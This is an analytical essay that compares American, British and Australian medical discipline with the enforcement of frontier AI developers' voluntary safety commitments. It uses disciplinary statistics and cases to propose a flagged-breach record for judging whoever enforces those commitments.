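# Lessons from medical self-regulation for enforcing AI developers' ethics commitments

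## How doctors are policed and what AI developers have promised

Self-regulation means that the members of an occupation or industry set and enforce their own rules. Medicine is the best-known case. Doctors have long argued that outsiders cannot judge medical work, and governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere accepted enough of that argument to let doctors write the profession's code of ethics and decide, for the most part, which colleagues had broken it. AI developers are now in a comparable position. Since 2023, the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have made a series of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety or ethics that no law required. Outsiders can check few of these promises, and the promises themselves include no penalty for breaking them.

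Medicine has regulated itself for more than a century and a half, and counts of the results exist for part of that time. This record is useful to anyone designing an enforcement scheme for AI commitments, or judging one that a company or a government has proposed. Unlike a doctor, who is one person with a licence to lose, a frontier developer is a large company that needs no licence to train a model.

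### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a nurse in an American hospital notices that one surgeon's patients keep coming back with the same avoidable injury. The nurse can report this to the hospital, the state medical board, or both, and so can a patient. The board is the public body that licenses doctors and can take their licences away.

Suppose the nurse reports the surgeon to the hospital. The surgeon operates there because the hospital has granted "clinical privileges", or permission to treat patients on its premises. Other doctors on the staff examine the surgeon's cases in a process called peer review. They may find nothing wrong, require a colleague to attend certain operations, or recommend that the hospital suspend or end the privileges. If patients seem to be in immediate danger, a department head can suspend the surgeon at once and leave the hearing until afterwards. The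 hospital's decision applies only to its own privileges, so the surgeon still has a licence and can apply to work at another hospital.

Congress tried to close that gap in 1986 with the law that created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal record of malpractice payments and of actions against practitioners. The National Law Review (2019) quotes the official description of it as a "flagging system", meant to prompt a closer look at someone's history. According to the National Practitioner Data Bank's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a hospital must report any professional review action that adversely affects a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, even if the doctor did not know about the investigation, or in exchange for the hospital dropping it. Hospitals do not report the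 investigation itself or a suspension that ends within 30 days, and the hospital generally decides whether the conduct could have harmed a patient. A hospital that wants to spare a colleague or itself a federal record can therefore tell which actions it would not have to report.

The nurse, a patient, another state's board or a government agency may also complain to the board. Some boards open an investigation without a complaint once a doctor has had a certain number of malpractice settlements in a certain time, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*. The board judges the doctor's conduct against the state's Medical Practice Act, which defines unprofessional conduct. Its staff collect records, interview the people involved and may ask outside specialists for an opinion.

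The American Association for Physician Leadership describes one such case, involving a physician it calls Dr. Abe. The board judged that the complaint had some merit, gathered more records, and sent them to experts in Dr. Abe's specialties, who thought poorly of what they read. It then scheduled a hearing on four formal charges: incomplete medical records, no documentation of informed consent, no documentation of a pain management agreement, and unprofessional conduct. The first three concern paperwork, presumably because a missing form is much easier to prove than bad judgement.

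The doctor and the board can then negotiate a settlement, called a consent order, or the board can hear both sides and rule. In North Carolina, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *Disciplinary Process*, a case typically becomes public only when the board issues charges or signs a consent order, so patients who book an appointment during the investigation usually don't know about it. The doctor is presumed innocent until the board proves its case, although a board can suspend a licence in an emergency. If the board finds a violation, its responses range from a compulsory training course or a fine, through a reprimand, probation or the loss of prescribing rights, to suspension or revocation of the licence. Researchers usually count serious disciplinary actions, which are the decisions that clearly limit a doctor's ability to practise.

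The board's action then goes into the NPDB. Patients cannot look it up there because only certain entities have access to the data bank, according to *Understanding the New National Practitioner Data Bank Reporting Requirements* in Birmingham Medical News. Hospitals must query the data bank before they grant or renew a doctor's privileges, according to *NPDB Reporting* by the health lawyer Christopher Eades. Within 24 hours of learning about a sanction, the Federation of State Medical Boards also alerts every other board that licenses the doctor, but those boards still have to open their own cases.

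### What a code, a licence, a board and peer review can each do

A code of ethics tells doctors what they owe to patients and to each other, but it does little else on its own. The American Medical Association (AMA) can expel a member who violates its code, but expulsion does not stop the doctor from practicing. The AMA's ethics council carries out almost no investigations and usually learns of a member's misconduct because a state board has already acted. The code matters in practice because every state refers to all or part of it in its own standard of professional conduct.

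States have power over doctors because practising without a licence is illegal. The Federation of State Medical Boards calls American licences "undifferentiated", meaning that the same licence covers a psychiatrist and a heart surgeon. Hospitals instead decide which operations each doctor may perform, by granting privileges.

State medical boards can demand evidence and revoke a doctor's license, but they depend heavily on others to report problems, and each board's authority covers only its own state. Peer reviewers, by contrast, work in the same hospital as the surgeon, understand the procedure and can interpret the chart. But they are also the surgeon's friends, competitors or sources of referrals, and the harshest penalty they can recommend is that the surgeon lose privileges at that hospital.

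### Codes came long before discipline

The AMA adopted its code in 1847, the year of its first meeting, but it had no licences to withdraw. Most American states set up licensing boards only in the last decades of that century. In Britain, the power to discipline came first. Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858 to keep a register of qualified doctors, and the GMC could strike off a doctor for "infamous conduct", a phrase it defined largely case by case. It first published *Good Medical Practice*, its general statement of what it expects from doctors, in 1995, as Asghari (2025) recounts in *Organizational Professionalism*.

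For a long time, neither country disciplined many doctors under this system, and the American figures are the clearest evidence. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, cite studies by Robert Derbyshire, a former president of the Federation of State Medical Boards, who found that boards disciplined about 0.06% of licensed doctors a year between 1963 and 1967, or roughly one in 1,700. The rate barely changed over the next five years, and in 1981 it was still 0.14%, or one in 700. The AMA itself had reported in 1961 that discipline by medical societies and boards was "inadequate".

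The low rate of discipline probably did not mean that there were few bad doctors. A Harvard study that Law and Hansen cite found that negligence had injured patients in about 1% of discharges from 51 New York hospitals in 1984, which is hard to reconcile with so few doctors needing attention. The rate of discipline also rose eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, which a decline in the quality of doctors can't explain. Over that period the boards gained money, investigators, more control over their own resources and some members who were not doctors. These changes came after malpractice suits had multiplied in the 1970s, insurance premiums had jumped, and consumer groups and newspapers had put pressure on the boards by asking what they were for. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from these figures alone which changes raised the rate.

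Doctors' financial interests could also explain the decades of lenient discipline, even if board members were diligent. Boards spent most of their early history deciding who could enter the profession. Economists who study licensing point out that barriers to entry keep fees up, which benefits doctors already in practice. Those doctors gain much less from having their own conduct examined. If the same doctors control both licensing and discipline, one would expect strict entrance rules and lenient discipline, which is more or less what the United States had.

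Doctors' claim to regulate themselves has weakened since then. Borow, Levi and Glekin (2013), in *Regulatory tasks of national medical associations*, describe a shift from treating self-regulation as a right to treating it as a privilege that the profession must earn by being fair and transparent. Of the five countries they compared, only Germany gave the national medical association a role in discipline. Britain made its larger reforms only in response to public scandals, including the murders by the general practitioner Harold Shipman.

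### What AI developers have promised

AI developers made their first big set of promises in July 2023, when the White House announced that it had secured commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023).

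There were eight commitments, and the full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means to attack them deliberately in search of dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outside experts. They would work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report with each significant new release. The last two commitments were to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. It is difficult to imagine what breaking the last one would look like, whereas a missing report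 is something that anyone can notice. (Researchers have since scored the companies' compliance.)

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every frontier model now meets that condition. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they named no one to decide when that had happened. There were no consequences for breaking the commitments. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day they were announced that some called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations.

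The second set of promises was more specific. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting out which severe risks it would test for and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

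That is a serious promise, but the same text leaves nearly every decision about it to the company. The developer sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk is below it. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details if it judges that disclosing them would do harm out of proportion to the benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking its adherence, but no clause covers what happens if it breaks the promise.

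The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. They were all seven companies from the White House announcement of July 2023, two from the September group (Cohere and IBM), and seven newcomers: xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation non-profit METR, named twelve companies with published policies, two of which (Magic and Nvidia) were not among the sixteen. Six signatories were therefore missing from METR's list about ten months after the deadline they had agreed to: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR may define a framework more strictly than those companies do. Still,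 publishing a document by a given date is about the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to keep, and neither government had reserved any power to act if a company failed to do it.

METR's index of these frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's is the oldest, dating from September 2023, and has changed substantially. The first version tied levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote it in 2026, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July is built around a roadmap of safety goals, periodic risk reports and external review of those reports.

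In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite acknowledges that many readers had taken the policy as a commitment to stop unilaterally under certain conditions, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression, even though the text had always said the policy could be revised. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, cautiously sided with the company in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is a reasonable view of what a company should do once it doubts its own promise. It is less comforting for anyone who relied on the promise, because Anthropic could revise its own commitments in a way that a doctor who finds a duty under the Medical Practice Act too demanding cannot.

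Anthropic has added some checks on itself. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can request external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In February 2026 the company also set a roadmap goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company declared this goal complete in October, ahead of schedule, but it relied on its own comparison to judge this. It left the original wording online, so outsiders can at least compare the goal with the claim.

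The newest collective promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories accepted four layers of control: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief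 executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

Amodei later went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), reporting that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and proposing legislation to require such evaluators, risk assessments and audits. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. These steps are costly, but Anthropic took them voluntarily and can reverse them.

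Some of AI developers' commitments are already becoming law. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The AMA's code is a fair precedent for cases where a statute now requires what a company once only promised, because the code also gained most of its force when states wrote it into their own rules.

### The tasks of an enforcement scheme

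Enforcing a promise against the party that made it requires six tasks. In American medicine, a different body often handles each task, while under the AI commitments the developer does most of them itself.

| Task | American medicine | AI voluntary commitments, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the duty | State Medical Practice Acts, drawing on the profession's code | Joint texts in general terms; each developer writes its own framework |
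| Bind someone to it | A licence in the name of one doctor | A company's signature, or a policy that the company can amend |
| Learn of breaches | Complaints, hospital reports, malpractice settlements | Company reports, journalists, staff who speak up |
| Check | Hospital peer review, board investigators, outside experts | Reviewers and evaluators whom the company lets in |
| Judge | The board, after a hearing or a settlement | Usually the company |
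| Penalise | Anything from a reprimand to revocation, with an entry in the NPDB | Nothing in the commitments themselves; loss of reputation |

The order of these tasks matters because failure at an early one leaves the later ones with nothing to work on. In the 1960s, American medical boards had a statute, a licence and the power to revoke it, which covered the first two tasks and the last one. But they had few investigators and heard little from doctors about other doctors, so they mostly didn't use that power. A government that wrote large fines into an AI law and did nothing else would repeat that arrangement.

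## How often medical discipline stops dangerous doctors

American medical boards discipline far more doctors than they did in the 1960s, but they still seldom suspend, restrict or revoke a licence. Robert Oshel, who used to oversee research at the NPDB, and Robert Steinbrook, a physician, published the fullest recent count in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, an October 2024 report from the consumer organisation Public Citizen. They counted 1,196 serious disciplinary actions in 2023 by the country's 64 state boards. (Thirteen states have a second board for osteopathic doctors, who train at separate schools.) From 2021 to 2023 the boards averaged 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors.

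The rate counts each licence as a doctor, but many American doctors hold licences in several states. The totals behind the rate imply about 1.54 million licences, whereas the Federation of State Medical Boards counted 1,082,187 licensed doctors in its *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025). Dividing the 2023 actions by the number of doctors gives about 1.1 per 1,000, or roughly one doctor in 900. This is still slightly too high, because it counts a doctor twice if two states suspend them.

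The rate also depends on which actions count as serious. Oshel and Steinbrook included revocations, suspensions, restrictions on practice, refusals to renew a licence, and licences that doctors gave up while under investigation. They left out probation because they thought most of its conditions were unenforceable, such as having a chaperone in the room during a pelvic exam. Public Citizen's older rankings counted probation and gave national rates of 3.72 per 1,000 for 2004 and 2.92 for 2008 (Public Citizen, 2009). An unknown part of the drop from those rates to 0.81 comes from the change of definition, so comparing them doesn't show how much discipline declined.

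The real fall in serious actions was smaller. Under the 2024 report's own definition, the boards took 1,493 serious actions in 2019 and a fifth fewer in 2023, while the number of licences kept growing. The pandemic may have contributed, but its effect cannot be separated out, according to the report.

### Differences between boards

Ohio's board took 1.82 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 licences, the highest rate of the 54 boards large enough to rank. Neighbouring Indiana had the lowest, 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are about equally likely to misbehave in every state, so they attribute the whole difference to the boards.

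Nobody has shown that this assumption is true. States differ in the age and specialties of their doctors, and a few clinics selling opioid prescriptions could raise one state's count for years. But the conclusion about Ohio and Indiana would hold even if the assumption were quite wrong, because if the two boards were equally strict, Ohio's doctors would have to misbehave almost eleven times as often as Indiana's.

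Pennsylvania is even better evidence, because one can compare a board with its own past. Its main board, which oversees almost 56,000 licences, took 84 serious actions in 2017, 47 in 2020, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, a steeper fall than any improvement in doctors' behaviour could explain. Some boards report to the NPDB months late, which can make the latest year's figure too low, but the NPDB confirmed the zero to Oshel and Steinbrook.

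Smaller gaps between states mean much less. Gavin's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* reports rates for 2010 to 2014 that John Harris and Elena Byhoff, two University of Michigan researchers, calculated with a statistical adjustment that makes the figures more reliable. They found 1.15 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors nationally, with Delaware highest at 2.71 and New York lowest at 0.64. In Public Citizen's ranking for 2021 to 2023, Delaware is 51st of 54 and New York is 12th. The two studies used different methods, which may account for some of the reversal. Delaware's board also took only seven serious actions in those three years, so two or three more would have moved it far up the ranking.

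The same thing seems to have happened in Alaska. According to *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026), Public Citizen's newest ranking, for 2023 to 2025, puts Alaska first, followed by Ohio and Alabama, with Indiana still last. In the previous ranking Alaska was 15th with five serious actions a year, and five more a year would have brought it level with Ohio.

Georgia came next to last again, with an average of 13.3 serious actions a year among about 55,000 doctors. Jason Jones, the board's executive director, replied that staffing had not kept pace with the number of cases, which had contributed to a backlog. The board plans to ask the legislature for 25 more positions. Georgia also spends much of doctors' licence fees on other things. A state audit had recommended six years earlier that the board keep the money, but lawmakers largely ignored its advice on funding,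 according to *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026). Georgia's low rate therefore probably reflects weak enforcement, though much of the fault lies with the people who set the board's budget.

Other boards' reactions have varied with their rank. When Wisconsin placed eighth in an earlier edition of the ranking, the chair of its board called it "an important measurement" in the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients*. In Connecticut, which ranked 37th in 2021, board members already shared some of Public Citizen's concerns, according to Connecticut Public (2021).

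McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026), who work closely with the boards, note in *Empowering Change* that there is no wide agreement that the variation in Public Citizen's data signals a problem in particular states. In their survey of board members and staff before a 2024 workshop, about 64% agreed that boards need to improve how they investigate and judge egregious wrongdoing, and about 9% disagreed. People who answer a survey about reforming boards may be keener on reform than their colleagues, but it is still striking that so many insiders agreed.

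### The missing target

Even an accurately measured rate would be hard to judge, because nobody knows what it should be. Boards would have taken 2,803 serious actions in 2023 if they had all matched Ohio, and 3,527 if they had all matched Kentucky, which led the ranking for 2017 to 2019 with a rate of 2.29. Oshel and Steinbrook acknowledge there is no evidence that even Kentucky's rate was high enough to protect patients. Harris also told Gavin that the right rate is unknown, though "no state should want to be in the extremes".

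The amount of harm in hospitals can't be used to set a target either. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a federal study which estimated that preventable events harmed 59,000 Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008, and nearly half of those events involved substandard care. Presumably most were single mistakes by competent doctors, and suspending their licences would have done no good.

A high disciplinary rate doesn't prove that a board works well. A board could raise its ranking by suspending careful doctors on weak evidence, and it would get no credit for preventing misconduct with an early private warning. The rate also doesn't show how long a board takes to deal with complaints. Arizona's main board ranked 11th for 2021 to 2023, but a September 2026 report found that it handled complaints so slowly that it put patients at risk, according to *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers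 patients* (Fischer, 2026).

### Doctors whom others had already flagged

A better test starts with doctors whom somebody else has already found reason to worry about. Since 1990 the NPDB has held both reports from hospitals and insurers and records of state board actions, so Oshel could check whether any board had acted against the reported doctors.

Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. Medical boards had at some time acted against 51.8% of them, counting actions as minor as a reprimand. No board had ever disciplined the other 8,200 or so, although their own colleagues had thought it necessary to restrict them.

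Peer reviewers had judged 933 of those doctors an immediate threat to health or safety. Boards had acted against only 54.1% of them, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points is small enough to be chance. This is perhaps the most damaging figure in the report, because the criticism assumes only that boards should react more strongly to worse warnings. It holds whatever the right rate of discipline is, and whether or not doctors behave equally well in every state.

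Malpractice payments are a weaker warning sign, because insurers sometimes settle a claim when fighting it would cost more, and patients sue some specialists far more often than others. Still, 9,837 doctors had five or more payments, a worse record than well over 99% of doctors who had practised since 1990. Boards had never taken any action against 75% of this group.

The test can make boards look worse or better than they are. Some hospital restrictions may not justify action on a licence, for instance when a surgeon is poor at one operation and agrees to stop doing it. Some of the doctors may have retired or died before a board could act. Many boards also send private letters of concern, which do not appear in the NPDB. But the test also counts board actions that were not responses to the hospital's warning. If a board reprimanded a doctor for bad record-keeping in 1995 and a hospital suspended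 the same doctor for dangerous surgery in 2015, the board is counted as having acted. Sometimes the hospital will have acted because the board already had. The share of hospital warnings that led a board to act is therefore probably below 51.8%, but the published figures are not enough to work out how far below.

Public Citizen (2011) reported 5,887 doctors against whom medical boards had taken no action despite hospital discipline, including 220 whom peer reviewers had found to be an immediate threat. It sent the evidence to the states whose boards had failed to act against at least half of such doctors. The totals are now about 8,200 doctors, including about 430 found to be an immediate threat. These are running totals, so new cases raise them unless boards also act on old ones, but publicity clearly did not eliminate the backlog.

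### Sexual misconduct

*Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* (AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) applied the same test to a single offence, sexual misconduct. Oshel co-wrote it with researchers from Public Citizen, so it is a closer look by the same group and not an independent confirmation. The researchers searched the NPDB for doctors with a report of this offence between 2003 and September 2013 and found 1,039.

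The study's best-known result is that boards had failed to discipline 70% of doctors for sexual misconduct that had led a hospital to restrict them or an insurer to pay a claim. That is 177 of 253 doctors. The percentage excludes the other 786 of the study's 1,039 doctors, who were in the data only because a board had disciplined them.

A finding by a hospital's own doctors made no obvious difference. Boards had taken no action for sexual misconduct against 95 of the 131 doctors with a hospital report, or 73%, compared with 85 of the 128 with a malpractice payment, or 66%. (Six doctors had both.)

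Boards were severe when they took up a case of sexual misconduct. About 89% of their reports on it included a serious action, against 68% for other offences, although this study counted probation as serious. The weakness was in which cases they took up, though some of the 177 may have received a penalty that the board recorded under another heading or imposed after the study ended. Most victims never report, according to the study, so even the 1,039 are "the tip of the iceberg".

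| Doctors whom others had flagged | Number | No board action | What would have counted as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital restricted privileges for over 30 days | 17,054 | 48.2% | Any action, at any time, for any reason |
| Peers judged them an immediate threat | 933 | 45.9% | The same |
| Five or more malpractice payments | 9,837 | 75% | The same |
| Hospital action or malpractice payment for sexual misconduct, 2003–2013 | 253 | 70% | Action for sexual misconduct in the same period |

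### What happens to complaints in Australia

The American data cover only people who have already attracted a formal report. Australia has had a regulator that records all complaints since 2010, so its data also show what happens to ordinary ones. *Outcomes of notifications to health practitioner boards* (Spittal, Studdert and colleagues, 2016) followed every complaint or report about a practitioner (a "notification") that the national agency received in 2011 and 2012, except those in New South Wales, which handles its own. It covers ten health professions, including nursing, dentistry and psychology. Doctors accounted for 4,504 of the 8,307 notifications.

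By mid-2015 the boards had closed 7,898 of these cases. They took no further action in 5,363, or 68%. They referred 867 to another body, such as the police, and in 850 they issued a caution, a reprimand or a fine, none of which stops anyone from practising.

In the remaining 818 cases, about one in ten, the practitioner's work came under some restriction. In 489 of them the board put conditions on the practitioner's registration, and in 308 the practitioner signed a binding undertaking, for example to accept random drug tests. A tribunal suspended or cancelled a registration in only 21 cases, involving 19 people, or one in every 376 closed notifications.

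The share of restrictions would be lower than one in ten for doctors alone. Dentists and psychologists had more than four times a doctor's odds of receiving a restriction, and nurses had nearly twice the odds, after adjusting for factors such as the type of complaint. It is unclear from the study whether boards were more lenient with doctors or the complaints about doctors were less serious.

The 68% includes some complaints that were unfounded, since anyone can complain, and some that fell below the level at which a board may act. In other cases, the practitioner had fixed the problem during the investigation, leaving no risk for the board to manage. Australian boards are also supposed to use the least force that will deal with a risk. The 68% is therefore not a failure rate. Spittal and colleagues could not tell how many of the 5,363 decisions were right, and readers of a regulator's annual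 report usually can't either.

Complaints about drug misuse had seven times the odds of ending in a restriction that complaints about clinical care had, and complaints about alcohol had more than four times the odds. Tests can establish drug use, and monitoring is an obvious remedy, whereas experts may disagree for months about whether an operation went badly through carelessness. Nearly 3,200 notifications concerned performance, which includes clinical care, but only four of the removals did. Reports from employers and colleagues were also more likely than patients' complaints to end in a restriction.

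In the United States, the North Carolina Medical Board also takes serious action in only a small share of cases. Its *2025 Annual Report* records 3,842 closed cases in the board's busiest year to date. Public Citizen's data show that the board averaged 27 serious actions a year against doctors between 2021 and 2023. That is roughly 0.7% of the 2025 caseload, though the years do not match and the caseload includes physician assistants and some others.

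### Cases behind the counts

Someone has to follow individual cases to learn how long a board took to act and whether the doctor stopped, because a count of disciplinary actions shows only that boards acted.

In Washington state, a patient complained to the medical commission in January 2022 about sexual misconduct by an obstetrician. Two more patients complained in 2023 and a fourth in 2024. The commission filed charges in April 2025, more than three years after the first complaint, and at least 84 patients have since sued over the doctor's care, according to *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026). Public Citizen ranked Washington's board ninth strictest in the country for 2021 to 2023, when the first three complaints came in.

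*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo et al., 2023) describes two older cases. In one, a nurse told the Michigan board in 2010 that the oncologist Farid Fata was harming patients. She suspected that he was giving them unnecessary drugs to bill their insurers. A year later the state wrote back that it had found no wrongdoing. Until 2013, Fata went on treating people for cancer they did not have. That year his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit, and federal authorities shut the practice down. He was sentenced to 45 years in prison. In complaint figures like the Australian ones, the nurse's report would appear as a case closed with no further action.

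The other case would look like a success in almost any statistics, including the test of flagged doctors, because the Texas board took two serious disciplinary actions against the doctor. The board received a report of sexual misconduct by a neurologist in May 2002, suspended him the following March, and in December 2004 barred him from seeing female patients for ten years. A former president of the board said the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal. The doctor began treating women again in 2014. A male patient complained of similar misconduct in 2015, and the doctor lost his licence in 2018.

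Researchers chose these cases because they are notorious. But McIntosh and colleagues also cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors, and in at least 20% of them somebody had ignored a report. All 280 cases eventually came to light, so the study cannot show how often an ignored report leads to nothing further.

### Judging an enforcer of AI commitments

There are so few frontier developers that rates of discipline are of almost no use for judging their regulator. If a regulator disciplined the twelve companies on METR's list at the rate Ohio disciplines doctors, it would take one serious action about every 46 years. A developer makes far more decisions that matter than a doctor does, so one would hope for a higher rate, but nobody could say how much higher. After five years without a penalty, outsiders could not tell from the rate whether the regulator was effective or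 idle. Comparing countries would not help much, since many of the same companies operate in all of them.

The test of flagged cases works even when there are few cases. Somebody other than the enforcer would list every credible finding that a developer had broken a commitment, whether from an outside evaluator, a court, a journalist with documents or the company itself. The criteria for the list have to be set in advance and must not depend on what the enforcer decided. Otherwise the list will consist mostly of cases in which the enforcer acted, just as the sexual misconduct data included 786 doctors only because a board had acted against them.

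Each entry should give the date of the first warning, who received it, what they did and when, and whether the conduct stopped. If the enforcer closes a case without acting, the entry should give the reason, because "no further action" can mean that the accusation was false, that the developer had already fixed the problem or that nobody investigated. The list should include private warnings, even if their contents stay confidential. Even with only five or six entries, readers could check whether the enforcer moved faster on a model that evaluators thought dangerous than on a late report. American medical boards mostly don't move faster on dangerous doctors than on administrative breaches.

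Speed matters more for AI than for medicine. Australian boards closed 74% of notifications within a year, which is respectable when a doctor will be in practice for decades. But a developer may replace a model within months, so a ruling after a year could concern a system that hardly anyone still uses. In the three years that Washington took, developers would release several generations of models.

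The six Seoul signatories missing from METR's list could be the first entries. Anyone can record their names and the deadline, and the space for an official penalty would be blank for all six. If a company turns out to have published a framework, its entry should note that and be closed.

The comparison with medicine is weakest at the reporting stage. Thousands of American hospitals and insurers have a legal duty to report doctors to the NPDB, and although some evade it, their reports made it possible to test the boards. AI developers have no comparable group of outsiders reporting on them. Most findings would have to come from the companies or from people they choose to let in, so a short list of findings could mean that developers kept their promises or that hardly anyone was able to check. Whoever publishes the list should therefore also publish who had access to each developer's evidence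 that year, and to how much of it.

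## Writing a promise that can be shown to be broken

Nobody can list a developer's broken commitments without knowing what counts as a breach. Whoever drafts a commitment therefore has to specify who must act, what they must do and by when, what evidence will show whether they did it, and who may change the text afterwards.

The American rule that hospitals must report restrictions of more than 30 days on a doctor's privileges to the NPDB settles nearly all of these. Someone with access to a hospital's files could compare the dates of each restriction with the entries in the data bank, without knowing anything about surgery. The hospital cannot rewrite the rule, because it is federal law. The exact threshold does let a hospital restrict a surgeon for 29 days and report nothing. But a run of 29-day restrictions would look odd to anyone who read the files, whereas the files would contain no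 similar evidence against a hospital that had merely promised to be open about dangerous colleagues.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a safety framework, and anyone could see that six of them were missing from METR's list after the deadline. The companies also promised not to deploy a model whose risks were above a threshold. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken this promise, because the company sets the threshold and measures the risk itself.

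### Why boards rarely punished medical misinformation

In July 2021 the Federation of State Medical Boards warned doctors that they risked discipline for spreading misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Saver (2024), in *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation*, counted how often boards punished doctors for falsehoods on any medical subject. The study covers every publicly reported disciplinary proceeding that led to a sanction in the five most populous states (California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania) from January 2020 to May 2023, though the Texas data stop in March 2022. Research assistants with legal training read the documents in each case and recorded every reason for the sanction, since boards often punish several offences at once.

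The 3,128 proceedings involved 6,655 offences. Negligence accounted for 1,911 of them and poor record-keeping for 990. Boards punished doctors 21 times for misleading their own patients and six times for misleading the public. They revoked no licences for either offence, although one Californian doctor surrendered a licence while under investigation. Most of the penalties were light, such as a public reprimand.

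Nobody knows how many doctors spread falsehoods in those years, so we can't calculate a rate from the six cases. But by December 2021, about two-thirds of American boards had seen an increase in complaints about doctors spreading COVID-19 misinformation. Some of the people responsible were also easy to find. Saver cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which traced 65% of the antivaccine content it measured on social media in 2021 to 12 people, at least four of them doctors.

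Boards had trouble partly because they had no agreed definition of misinformation. It was unclear whether to compare a doctor's statement with published research, professional associations' guidance or something else, and the evidence on a new disease keeps changing. Doctors also have a constitutional right to free speech, which protects even some false statements. California passed a law in 2022 to clarify what its boards could punish. One federal court blocked it as unconstitutionally vague, another court reached a different result, and the legislature later repealed it.

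The victims were also unlikely to complain. A patient with a surgical injury usually knows that something went wrong, but a person who refused a vaccine after watching a doctor's video may never connect a later illness to that doctor. Boards mostly wait for complaints, and they may doubt that a speech to strangers counts as practising medicine even when they receive one. Saver thinks these priorities are poor policy, because a falsehood told to the public may do wider damage than one told to a patient.

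The study counts cases, so it cannot separate these causes. But bad record-keeping has no obvious victim either, and boards punished doctors for it 990 times, which suggests that ease of proof matters a great deal. This evidence is not conclusive, because many of those charges were probably added to cases that began with an injured patient. The case of Simone Gold, a doctor who founded an antivaccine group and promoted discredited COVID-19 treatments, also suggests that ease of proof matters. California's board made her licence inactive only after she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the Capitol riot of January 2021. The plea gave the board documentary proof, so it did not have to argue about virology.

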